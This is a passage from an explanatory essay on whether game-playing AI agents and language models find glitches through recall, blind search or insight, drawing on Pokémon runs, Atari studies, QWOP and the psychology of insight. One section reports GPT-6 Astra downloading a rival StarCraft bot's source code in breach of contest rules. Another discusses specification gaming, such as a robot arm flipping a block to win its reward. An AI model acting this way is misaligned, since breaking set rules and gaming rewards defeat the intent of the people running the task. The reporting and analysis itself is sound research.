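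Looking for the tea is better evidence of recall than giving the guards a drink would have been. A model could work out from Pokémon Blue that the guards are thirsty, but nothing in that game could have led it to look for an item from a different one.

### Fainting as transport

When all of a player's Pokémon faint, the player "blacks out", loses half their money, and wakes up at a Pokémon Center, where Pokémon are healed. The designers intended this as a penalty, but speedrunners use it to avoid a long walk and call it a death warp. Like Panama Joe's deliberate deaths in Montezuma's Revenge, this exploit doesn't rely on a glitch.

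Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes made its whole team faint instead of trying to walk out of a difficult place. Google attributes this to "context poisoning", in which false statements about the game get into the model's goals and summaries and take a long time to remove. Errors could persist in several places, because the model summarised its actions every 100 turns and compressed the summaries every 1,000, while a second copy of Gemini reviewed its play every 25 turns. The model also had information from the game's memory, a map of explored squares labelled by type, and two tools, one for planning routes and one for boulder puzzles.

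Claude did something similar. *on getting unstuck*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says Claude repeatedly knocked out its own Pokémon because it thought blacking out might take it somewhere other than a Pokémon Center. Dexerto's *Google Gemini AI took over 800 hours to finish classic Pokemon game* reports that viewers of Claude's stream saw it deliberately make all its Pokémon faint. Neither account reproduces what the model wrote at the time. According to qingze, the stream's set-up has at various times included text read from the game's memory, a navigation tool, a knowledge base and a second Claude acting as a critic.

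Claude probably wasn't recalling the speedrunners' technique, at least not accurately, because the technique depends on knowing where you will wake up. Gemini's case is harder to judge because it could have read about death warps, read the ordinary rule in a guide, or learned what happens by losing a battle. Ecoffet and colleagues' agent learned to die on purpose in Montezuma's Revenge without any access to players' writing, but nobody can say the same of Gemini.

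OpenAI's GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps, compared with 18,184 for the earlier o3, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*. No published account seems to describe a GPT model fainting on purpose in Pokémon.

The accounts of these runs also don't describe any model using the programming errors that players have documented in Red and Blue, though some of those errors let a player skip most of the game. One likely reason is that the models had no need to hurry, since Gemini's instructions were to beat the game, not to beat it quickly. Another is that many of these glitches take careful movement, which models are bad at. Ashok and colleagues gave five models 500 short tasks in ten Game Boy games, and the best, Gemini 3.6 Flash, completed 49.3 per cent. The models often failed at tasks as basic as walking up to an object and using it.

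A model can also fail to take an action it can describe. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a test of models on adventure games, includes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-4o could describe the right action when asked but didn't carry it out in the game.

### An escape that nobody had written about

Google says Gemini could not have recalled one trick it used. On Pokémon Blue's Cycling Road, a slope pushes the player south unless something is in the way. The player can leave two squares there only by going north, which takes a quick series of button presses. Zhang's program paused between presses, so Gemini got stuck when it landed on one of these squares. Over four hours, it tried walking, an item called ESCAPE ROPE and a move called DIG without success. It then used FLY, a move that carries the player to any town they have already visited.

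Google argues that this can't have come from the training text because the situation never occurs in an existing game. The trap was indeed new, because it came from the way Zhang's program sent the inputs. But the solution required only knowing that FLY takes you to a town, which is in any guide to the game. Google's point that players don't typically use FLY to escape is a better argument for some originality. The model very probably recalled what the move does and, after trying the usual methods, worked out that it would help here.

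### GPT-6 Astra copies a StarCraft bot

In October 2026, a language model in the StarSkirmish contest got a better program by copying one. Kai McPheeters created the contest, in which language models write programs, called bots, to play StarCraft: Brood War, a strategy game where players gather resources, build armies and fight. According to Clubic's *GPT-6 Astra a tenté de tricher à StarCraft*, each model works alone and has an hour to write a bot in C++, and a bot wins by destroying all of its opponent's buildings.

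On 2 October, McPheeters wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had "just cheated" by downloading a copy of Stardust, according to La Nación's *Pusieron a un bot de GPT-6 Astra a jugar al StarCraft* (2026). Stardust, which Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen wrote in 2020, is the top human-written bot in BASIL, a ranking of StarCraft programs. Astra's own bot had been losing to strong opponents. McPheeters restored the earlier version of the code and let Astra continue, and a few hours later he reported that its bot was beating top programs. It is unclear from the accounts whether he also removed what Astra had read of Stardust from its working memory, so the copy may have contributed to the later wins.

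Astra used a gap in the contest's set-up, since it evidently had internet access, but it found no error in StarCraft. Whether using that gap counts as an exploit or simply as breaking a rule depends on the rules. Bauer writes in *GPT-6 Astra schummelt bei StarCraft-Experiment und kopiert einfach einen bestehenden Bot* that the models could train against established bots but were expressly forbidden to read their source code. If so, "cheating" is a fairer description here than it was for box surfing.

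McPheeters wrote that Astra "got frustrated". *Модель GPT-6 Astra скачала чужого бота во время турнира StarCraft* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, objects that the reports describe a sequence of events and don't prove that the model had human emotions or intended to break the rules. None of the reports quotes Astra's reasoning, which would be the best evidence of why it downloaded the bot. How Astra knew about Stardust is also unclear. The bot has won well-known competitions and its code is public, so Astra's training text may have covered it. StarSkirmish also uses Stardust as the 100-point reference on its scale, so Astra may have learned of it there.

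People had used the same shortcut before. In 2018, entrants flooded StarCraft AI tournaments with barely changed copies of Locutus, Nielsen's bot before Stardust. Because of this, Stardust's licence, which Bauer quotes, forbids entering modified copies in StarCraft AI competitions without Nielsen's written consent.

### Models that read the code

Language models can also look for errors without playing, by reading a game's code, as the players behind the 2026 Super Mario Bros. run did. *Network expert Glenn Fiedler warns game programmers to fix game code vulnerabilities* (Takahashi, July 2026) reports a warning from Fiedler, who writes software that many online games use to exchange data. He had advised game developers to avoid generative AI. But on a friend's recommendation, he had Claude Fable 5 review his own libraries, some ten years old, which he had believed were completely secure.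 It found security flaws, and he worked through the first night to fix them. He expects AI to expose massive flaws in game libraries like his.

The flaws were new to Fiedler, so the model was probably not repeating a published bug report. It may well have recalled the general kinds of mistakes programmers make, but it had to find where they occurred in his code.

Security flaws differ from speedrunning glitches, but the two can overlap, since arbitrary code execution is a serious security problem in any program connected to the internet. Fiedler had the original source code, while players of an old cartridge game usually have only the machine code, which is much harder to read.

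Language models are starting to help with that too. In *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, Lewis describes using Claude to reconstruct the code of a Nintendo 64 game. The programmer Simon Willison explains that the game is Snowboard Kids 2, from 1999, and that the method is "matching" decompilation. The model reads a piece of machine code and writes C code meant to do the same thing. When a compiler turns that C code back into machine code, the result has to contain exactly the original instructions in the same order. This makes mistakes easy to detect and preserves the game's bugs, because code that corrected a bug would compile to different instructions.

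Lewis's project produces code that people or models could search for glitches, but it doesn't search for them itself. Players already have reconstructed code for Super Mario 64 and a full disassembly of Super Mario Bros., so a model could study the code for either game, suggest an error and test it in an emulator. A web search on 4 December 2026 found no confirmed case of a language model finding a new glitch in a game that speedrunners had studied. The search didn't cover news sites or research papers, so it could have missed one.

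Anyone who claims that a language model found a glitch by itself will have to rule out that it was recalling a published explanation. Players have explained the best-known errors in these games, sometimes with the relevant code. A model that identifies the six-slot error in Super Mario Bros. today might be analysing the program or repeating the notes to the 2026 run.

### How to test for recall

The easiest test is to ask the model about the game before it plays. Ashok and colleagues asked models how to progress through four Pokémon games. The models recovered nearly all the steps in the official games Red and Crystal, but less than 30 per cent in the fan-made Brown and Prism. The researchers then had Gemini 3.6 Flash play. In Red, it planned on the first frame to trigger a scene by walking out of the starting town. Within 100 rounds of planning and acting, it had won a battle, reached the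 next city and come back with a parcel. In Brown, it never left the starting town.

Such a quiz can show that a model knows something, but it can't prove that it doesn't. The wrong question may fail to bring out a fact that the model would use in the middle of a game. A researcher can also give a model a game that came out after its training. qingze did roughly this with Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, a fan-made game released in January 2026. In qingze, in *The Brave Wanderer*, the same version of Claude plays it with the same set-up and the same limit of 2,000 turns:

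| | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Furthest point | First badge and the road beyond | First mission of the prologue |
| Equivalent human playing time | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Times the model wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |

qingze calls the difference a rough price for memorised walkthroughs but acknowledges that the comparison isn't clean, because the new game's first area is a much nastier maze. The model hadn't lost all its knowledge either. The player's base is a warehouse from FireRed, and the model correctly recalled that the original had doors with passwords.

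This would be a bigger problem in a test for glitches. Fans usually make such games by modifying an official one, so much of the original program remains, including its errors. A model could use a FireRed glitch in Team Rocket Edition and appear to have discovered something in a game that nobody had written about.

Changing a familiar game can separate recall from discovery more clearly. qingze plans to rearrange FireRed's map so that memorised directions send the model the wrong way. A researcher could do the same with a glitch, for example by modifying Montezuma's Revenge so that the treasure room curse works only if Joe pushes left. The published instructions are to push right, so a model that keeps doing that is following what it has read. A model that finds the new direction has discovered something, although the old instructions may have given it the idea of pushing against a wall.

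Superficial changes to a game are not enough to stop a language model from recognising it. Tic-tac-toe, for example, can be disguised as a game in which two players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. Arranging the numbers in a magic square turns this back into the ordinary game. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) measured how often six models named tic-tac-toe in their written reasoning when playing disguised versions. The rate ranged from 59 to nearly 100 per cent in what appears to be this number game, and from 26 to 63 per cent in a variant that seems to add five to every number. These are minimum rates of recognition, since a model may recognise a game without naming it.

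A private game, built for the test and kept offline, gives the clearest evidence of whether a language model can find glitches it hasn't read about. Nobody could have read about box surfing before OpenAI published its hide-and-seek game. The small games in Jiang and colleagues' benchmark come close, since AI agents had built them, and Claude Opus 4.6's results there are good evidence that a language model can find bugs without having read about them. But even in a private game, the model has general knowledge of how games go wrong. A model that stood on a box and tried to pick it up might be repeating what Half-Life 2 players wrote about prop flying.

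## Does finding a glitch take insight or only search?

A player or learning agent can find a glitch by search, which means trying many possibilities until one works, or by insight, which means working out how the game must behave. A language model that finds a glitch in a private game can't have read about it, but it may still have found it by search. The same is true of the seekers that learned box surfing, and of many human players. Psychologists have studied a similar distinction in people for decades, and they disagree about how real it is.

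### Search and insight in people

In analytical problem solving, people work step by step and can say afterwards exactly how they did it. When they solve a problem by insight, they get stuck and then the answer comes suddenly, sometimes with an "aha!" feeling. According to *Real World Problem-Solving*, people who solve a problem this way find it hard to describe the steps, but generally understand the problem fully once they have solved it. The "aha!" feeling is not a reliable sign of insight, since either can occur without the other.

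A classic puzzle, the mutilated checkerboard, shows the difference between search and insight. The task is to cover a 64-square board that is missing two diagonally opposite corners with 31 dominoes. A person can try arrangements for hours without success, but thinking about the colours shows that none can work. Every domino covers one black and one white square, and the two missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain.

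Many psychologists think that people solve such puzzles by changing how they picture the problem. *Intuition and Insight* describes representational change theory, which holds that existing knowledge can lead people to impose restrictions on themselves, leaving them stuck until they drop one. Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon argued that insight is nothing special, and that these puzzles are hard only because the number of possibilities is huge or unclear, so the solver needs a good way of choosing what to try. *Insight into the ten-penny problem* reports that when Kaplan and Simon made the important features of the checkerboard easier to notice, more people solved it. Both sides can explain that result, since a hint could either narrow the search or change how people picture the problem. *Tracing Cognitive Processes in Insight Problem Solving* calls the evidence for a sudden change inconclusive,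 and quotes a suggestion that the change only seems sudden because people have little access to their own thinking.

Threecreepio's switch from testing the first quest of Super Mario Bros. to testing the second fits the idea of representational change well, because nothing had required him to test only the first. Kaplan and Simon could equally say that he had moved his search to a better place.

For glitches, understanding the game matters more than finding the answer suddenly. A player who predicts a glitch by reading the program line by line is solving the problem analytically, in psychologists' terms, but the find counts as insight here because the player has worked out how the game must behave.

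### Four tests

To help distinguish insight from search, an observer can ask whether the finder can repeat the glitch from a new starting point, carry it over to another game, explain it, and predict another glitch.

An agent that can repeat a glitch from a new start has not just memorised a sequence of inputs. The Q\*bert network failed this test in most of its games. The seekers in hide-and-seek passed it, since they learned to surf even though the walls and starting positions changed from game to game. An agent can therefore pass by practising from many different starts, without knowing why the trick works.

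The second test is harder to pass through practice. The players who took an error they knew from The Lost Levels and made it work in the original game clearly passed. Most Atari agents can't attempt it, since researchers train a separate network for each game. The test can also be unfair to people. Someone who fully understands the bonus countdown in Q\*bert may have nowhere else to use that knowledge, because no other game stores its numbers in the same order. General habits, such as MUGG's of making two events happen at once, carry over better.

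Asking for an explanation is the natural way to test a person's insight into a glitch, but the person who explains a glitch is often not the one who found it, as with LuigiSidekick's crash in The Lost Levels. A language model can also give a correct explanation that it has read somewhere. An agent without language can't explain anything, so researchers have to change the game and watch what the agent does.

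A correct prediction is the best evidence of insight, because it requires some understanding of situations that nobody has tried. Simplistic6502 made one when he worked out from the code where the processor would go if the player's state held the number $84. A single prediction can come true by luck, so a fair test has to count failed predictions too.

### Agents and people in altered Atari games

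Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, changed Atari games slightly and compared how well agents and people coped. Atari's source code isn't public, so their software, HackAtari, overwrites numbers in the console's memory while a game runs. It offers more than 200 changes to over 33 games, most of which make the game easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the cars stand still. In Kangaroo, the monkeys and their coconuts are harmless. In Space Invaders, the shields move one or three pixels to the right, which people often don't notice.

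The researchers chose easier versions because an agent that does worse in an easier game probably never learned what its high score seemed to show. A lower score in a harder game may just be due to the extra difficulty.

The study recruited ordinary players online, with at least eight for each of 15 games. The paper gives the total as 128 in one place and 134 in another. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original game.

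People did better on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games, and much better in 11 of those. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that chase the player but also raised the reward for robbing a bank. They did clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze. IMPALA, the best of the agents that learned directly from the screen, lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games, and the other agents of this kind lost even more.

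An agent can play Pong well for the wrong reason. The computer's paddle follows the ball, so its height is a good clue to the ball's. Blüml and colleagues describe earlier work in which agents had learned to return the ball by using the position of that paddle. When researchers hid the paddle or changed how it moved, the agents played worse. Nobody could have seen this from their scores. Even maps of the parts of the screen that affected the agents' choices were misleading, because they highlighted the ball as well as both paddles.

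The study's title overstates what the experiment tested. A footnote defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to simpler versions of a task, a narrow meaning that few readers would guess. The comparison also favored people, who knew from everyday life that a stopped car is easy to walk past and could keep learning during the 15-minute test, while the agents got no further training on the altered game. IMPALA still scored above the usual expert human benchmark on average in the altered games, so the study measures how much performance changes rather than who plays better.

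The researchers also tested agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture. These agents coped well with changes of colour, and one type, which chooses its moves with a decision tree, lost less than 30 per cent in nine of the 15 games. But most of them still did much worse when the rules changed.

Nobody in the study was looking for glitches, but the results make it less likely that an agent that uses a glitch understands its cause. A researcher could test this directly with box surfing by having trained seekers play a version in which the movement force no longer works on top of a box. If they kept climbing onto boxes and pushing, they would be repeating a habit that had earned reward, whereas a person would probably give up after a few attempts.

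### Creativity, loopholes and trial and error

Lehman and colleagues treat such finds as evidence that evolution in a computer is creative. They use a common definition of creativity, which requires an invention to be both original and effective. Natural evolution has produced several kinds of wing and many ways of getting energy, and people would call an engineer creative for inventing any of them. They argue that it would therefore be parochial not to call evolution creative.

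Two of their examples involve games. In NERO, released in 2005, players train robot soldiers that evolve during play. During development, the robots were supposed to learn to go round walls, but they developed a wiggle that let them go up the walls because of a little-known bug in the game's engine. In a 1997 contest at the University of Texas, students' programs played five-in-a-row on an endless board. One evolved program won many games by placing a piece extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored copy of the board to include that piece, ran out of memory and crashed.

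Both finds are original and effective, but the definition covers only the result, not how it came about. The player of Telefang who paused to get rid of a phone call also found something original and effective, and few people would call that creative. If originality means that nobody else knew the trick, the Q\*bert agent's way of killing Coily stopped being original when players on a forum recognised it, although the agent hadn't changed. Lehman and colleagues compare these algorithms to lawyers who find loopholes, but concede that evolution lacks human foresight and intention. That concession matters a great deal to the question of insight, because a good lawyer can say what a law was meant to achieve and which other laws have the same gap.

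The researchers have a better reply to anyone who finds the results obvious. Nobody can predict in general what a program will do without running it, and people overestimate how predictable an event was once they know what happened. This is a good reason to believe the researchers were surprised. But their surprise is evidence of what they expected, and their expectations can be wrong whether the algorithm searched cleverly or blindly.

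In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of a goal without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down. They blame the goal rather than the learning method. For someone who develops learning methods, they argue, such a result is even a good sign, because the agent found a new way to do exactly what it was told.

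They support this by noting that when a goal contains a small mistake, a very good algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit it, while a poorer one misses it and ends up closer to what the designer wanted. Exploiting the mistake therefore reflects the algorithm's ability. But that ability may come from trying more possibilities, so the observation fits pure search as well as ingenuity.

Krakovna and colleagues also place the flipped block on the same spectrum as Move 37, which astonished Go experts when the program AlphaGo played it in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. They see no objective way to separate the two kinds of solution. Speedrunning illustrates the point, since one category can ban a glitch that another allows. The player's skill is the same in both, so deciding whether a glitch fits the goal can't settle whether finding it took insight.

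A sceptic could still see only trial and error in these discoveries. The error in Q\*bert had been in the cartridge since 1983, and the training method found it by making random changes and keeping whatever scored well. The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan made a similar point about animals more than a century ago. His terrier Tony could open the garden gate, which looked intelligent to anyone who saw only the finished trick. Morgan had watched the dog learn it gradually, through many clumsy attempts, and concluded that it had needed no insight. People who watch a video of a seeker riding a box also see only the finished trick, because the video leaves out the 380 million games that came before.

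The sceptic is probably right about most of the learning agents, but two parts of the argument are weak. The loophole's prior existence proves little, because the error in Super Mario Bros. had also been there all along, and the 2026 run still took a great deal of reasoning. Trial and error doesn't distinguish agents from people either, since MUGG describes his own method in nearly those words. If Kaplan and Simon are right, even the players' cleverest steps were a kind of search. The useful comparison is then how many attempts each side needed and what made each attempt more likely to succeed.

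### How a rare glitch becomes nearly certain

Let p be the chance of hitting a glitch in one game, and N the number of games. The chance of missing it in one game is 1 − p. If each game is independent of the others, the chance of missing it in all N games is (1 − p)^N, and the chance of hitting it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose that a glitch turns up once in 2,000 games on average, so that p = 0.0005, and that a game lasts five minutes. An agent that trains for 200 million frames then plays about 11,100 games:

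| Who is playing | Games | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| One person for 15 minutes | 3 | 0.15 per cent |
| One owner of the game | 100 | 4.9 per cent |
| One agent | 11,111 | 99.6 per cent |
| A thousand owners | 100,000 | over 99.99 per cent |

Every player in the table has the same chance of finding the glitch in each game, so the agent does better than a single owner only because it plays more. If that chance is p, then as a rule of thumb, playing 3/p games gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding the glitch at least once, which is 6,000 games here.

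At least one of the thousand owners would almost certainly see the glitch. About 48 would see it exactly once, and only one or so would see it more than once. A person who has seen something strange once can't compare it with anything, and may blame the console. Mr SQL was roughly in this position with the Q\*bert bug. FujiSkunk habitually tugged on the joystick early, which probably raised his own p without his knowing it.

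Real training breaks some of the formula's assumptions. Games are not independent if an agent plays nearly the same game every time, as it may in a deterministic emulator, and the repeats then add little chance of finding the glitch. The value of p also changes with the agent's play. It can fall if the agent settles into a routine that avoids the trigger, and it is zero if the agent lacks the necessary button. An agent can also hit a glitch without learning to use it. The agent in the table would hit the glitch five or six times on average, and it might not learn from so few examples.

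In these terms, search increases N and insight increases p. Learning also increases p, but an agent that learns from the score usually needs to hit the glitch first, or at least score points on the way to it. A person who understands the game can increase p before anyone has hit the glitch. The last 12 frames of the 2026 Super Mario Bros. run are an extreme case, because no realistic N would make up for the tiny p of random input.

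### When both sides find the same glitch

Players and agents may find the same glitch independently because it is easy for anyone to hit, as with luring Coily off the pyramid in Q\*bert. This explanation is simpler than supposing that they think alike. Researchers can check how easy a glitch is to find by repeating the training and counting how many separate runs find it.

Agents and human players may also spend their time in the same places because both are trying to score points. Players and Go-Explore both found the treasure room curse in Montezuma's Revenge, in the room with the most valuable objects. The agents and testers who found the same exploits in NHL 26 had been trying to score against the same goalie. A researcher could test this explanation by removing the reward for treasure. If agents then rarely find the curse, the score was guiding their search.

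Knowledge may also have passed between human players and agents. Language models can get it most obviously from their training text, but it can also come from the people who set up an experiment, as when Cook and colleagues chose the level for their Celeste search. Small details can help to detect copying, because two versions of a glitch found independently tend to differ in ways that don't affect the result. The agent's version of the Coily trick differed from Swingle's in this way, whereas a copy would more likely have repeated the published jump.

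In an experiment described in Lehman and colleagues' collection, Richard Lenski and colleagues used Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. They tested whether the programs would evolve the ability to do the hardest logical task available, checking whether two 32-bit numbers are equal. About half of the separate populations did, each in a different way, using between 17 and 43 instructions. In several populations, some of the mutations along the way were harmful, and in two cases a mutation halved the program's fitness before a later one completed the task. Search without understanding can therefore reach the same result repeatedly by different routes, and can sometimes get there through changes that are harmful at first.

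If a search without understanding finds a glitch, the glitch can be found without insight. A player who found the same glitch may still have done so through insight.

### QWOP: what a demonstration added

In QWOP, a browser game that Bennett Foddy made in 2008, the player uses the keys Q, W, O and P to move a runner's thighs and calves. The runner has to cover 100 metres, but most people fall over within a few steps. The programmer Wesley Liao trained an agent on the game and then deliberately gave it an expert's knowledge, so QWOP is a useful case where human knowledge is known to have reached the agent.

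Gizmodo's *An AI Was Taught to Play the World’s Hardest Video Game* describes the first stage. Liao's agent earned reward for moving forward and gaining speed, and lost reward when the runner's torso came too close to the ground. Playing alone, it learned to reach the finish slowly by scraping along on its knees. Liao then recorded himself playing with longer strides, which helped a little, but the agent didn't learn advanced players' technique of swinging the legs up and forward for extra momentum.

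He then asked Kurodo, one of the world's fastest QWOP players, for help, and Kurodo recorded 50 videos. The best results came from 25 hours of the agent playing alone, 15 hours of learning from Kurodo's runs, and another 25 hours alone. The agent now ran the 100 metres in 1 minute 8 seconds, a top-ten time but about 20 seconds slower than the human record.

Less than a week after that report, Liao had trained a new agent that learned from the earlier one. According to Gizmodo's *40 Hours of Training Was All an AI Needed*, he removed the penalties for a low torso, vertical movement and bent knees, and rewarded only forward speed. After 40 hours of training, the agent's best run took 47.34 seconds. The best human time was then 48.34 seconds, set by the Japanese player gunmaneko.

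The agent failed at first because scraping along on the knees is stable, and a small change towards a proper stride makes the runner fall more often before it makes him faster. Training therefore keeps returning the agent to the knee scrape. Another engineer, in a tutorial for the electronics distributor DigiKey, trained an agent without recordings of human play, and it too scooted along the ground and struggled with the hurdle at 50 metres. Human beginners often end up on their knees as well, so the poor gait is probably easy to find.

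Kurodo's videos gave the agent examples of a stride that its own variations would rarely have produced, in effect raising p. The agent still had to search, since most of its training time before and after the videos was its own play, and the final 47.34 seconds came from a reward for speed alone. Liao also changed the reward, so we can't tell from his experiment how much the videos contributed to that record. A useful comparison would be an agent trained from scratch for the same number of hours, with only the reward for speed.

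Human players have since passed Liao's agent. *qwop-gym*, the page of another QWOP project, gives the best human time as 45.53 seconds, nearly two seconds faster than Liao's agent. The project's own best agent took 5.3 seconds on the game's internal clock, which runs about ten times slower than real time, while the best human took 4.6. The agent's time was fast enough for fifth place on the leaderboard.

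### The finds that nobody reports

Published cases are a biased sample of what agents do. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for anecdotes about surprising results, received 90 submissions and printed 32 of them, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. Researchers had no reason to submit an anecdote about an agent that played normally. Krakovna and colleagues collected around 60 examples of specification gaming, and their list also contains only cases where it happened.

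Suppose 100 groups each train an agent on some old game, and each has a 2 per cent chance of finding a striking exploit. By the same formula, the chance that at least one group finds one is 87 per cent. A reader who sees only that group's paper could easily think that agents find such exploits most of the time.

On the other hand, agents may exploit errors more often than the literature suggests, though mostly dull ones. Lehman and colleagues write that most such surprises never reach print, because researchers see a bug as an obstacle, fix it and rerun the experiment. The memorable cases involve a famous game or a funny video, neither of which has much to do with how hard the glitch was to find.

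Hardly anyone reports the glitches that agents fail to find. To count them, researchers need a list of known glitches before the agent starts, as Wang and colleagues had when they tested TITAN. Speedrunning communities have much longer lists for games such as Super Mario 64. A researcher could remove the glitches that need inputs the agent doesn't have, train many agents, and publish the share of the remaining glitches that each agent found, including the runs that found nothing. The glitches that agents never find would be especially informative, because players must have reached them by some route that the agents' search doesn't cover.

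Players' accounts are also biased. People post the tricks that worked but seldom their failed attempts, and they naturally put the steps in a logical order. If people have little access to their own thinking, as some psychologists suspect, even an honest account may describe more reasoning and less trial and error than there was. Threecreepio's notes are unusual because they record months of enemy combinations that led nowhere. They also show how strong hindsight is, because once you know that Goombas become Buzzy Beetles in the second quest, it is hard to see why he didn't think of it until Christmas.
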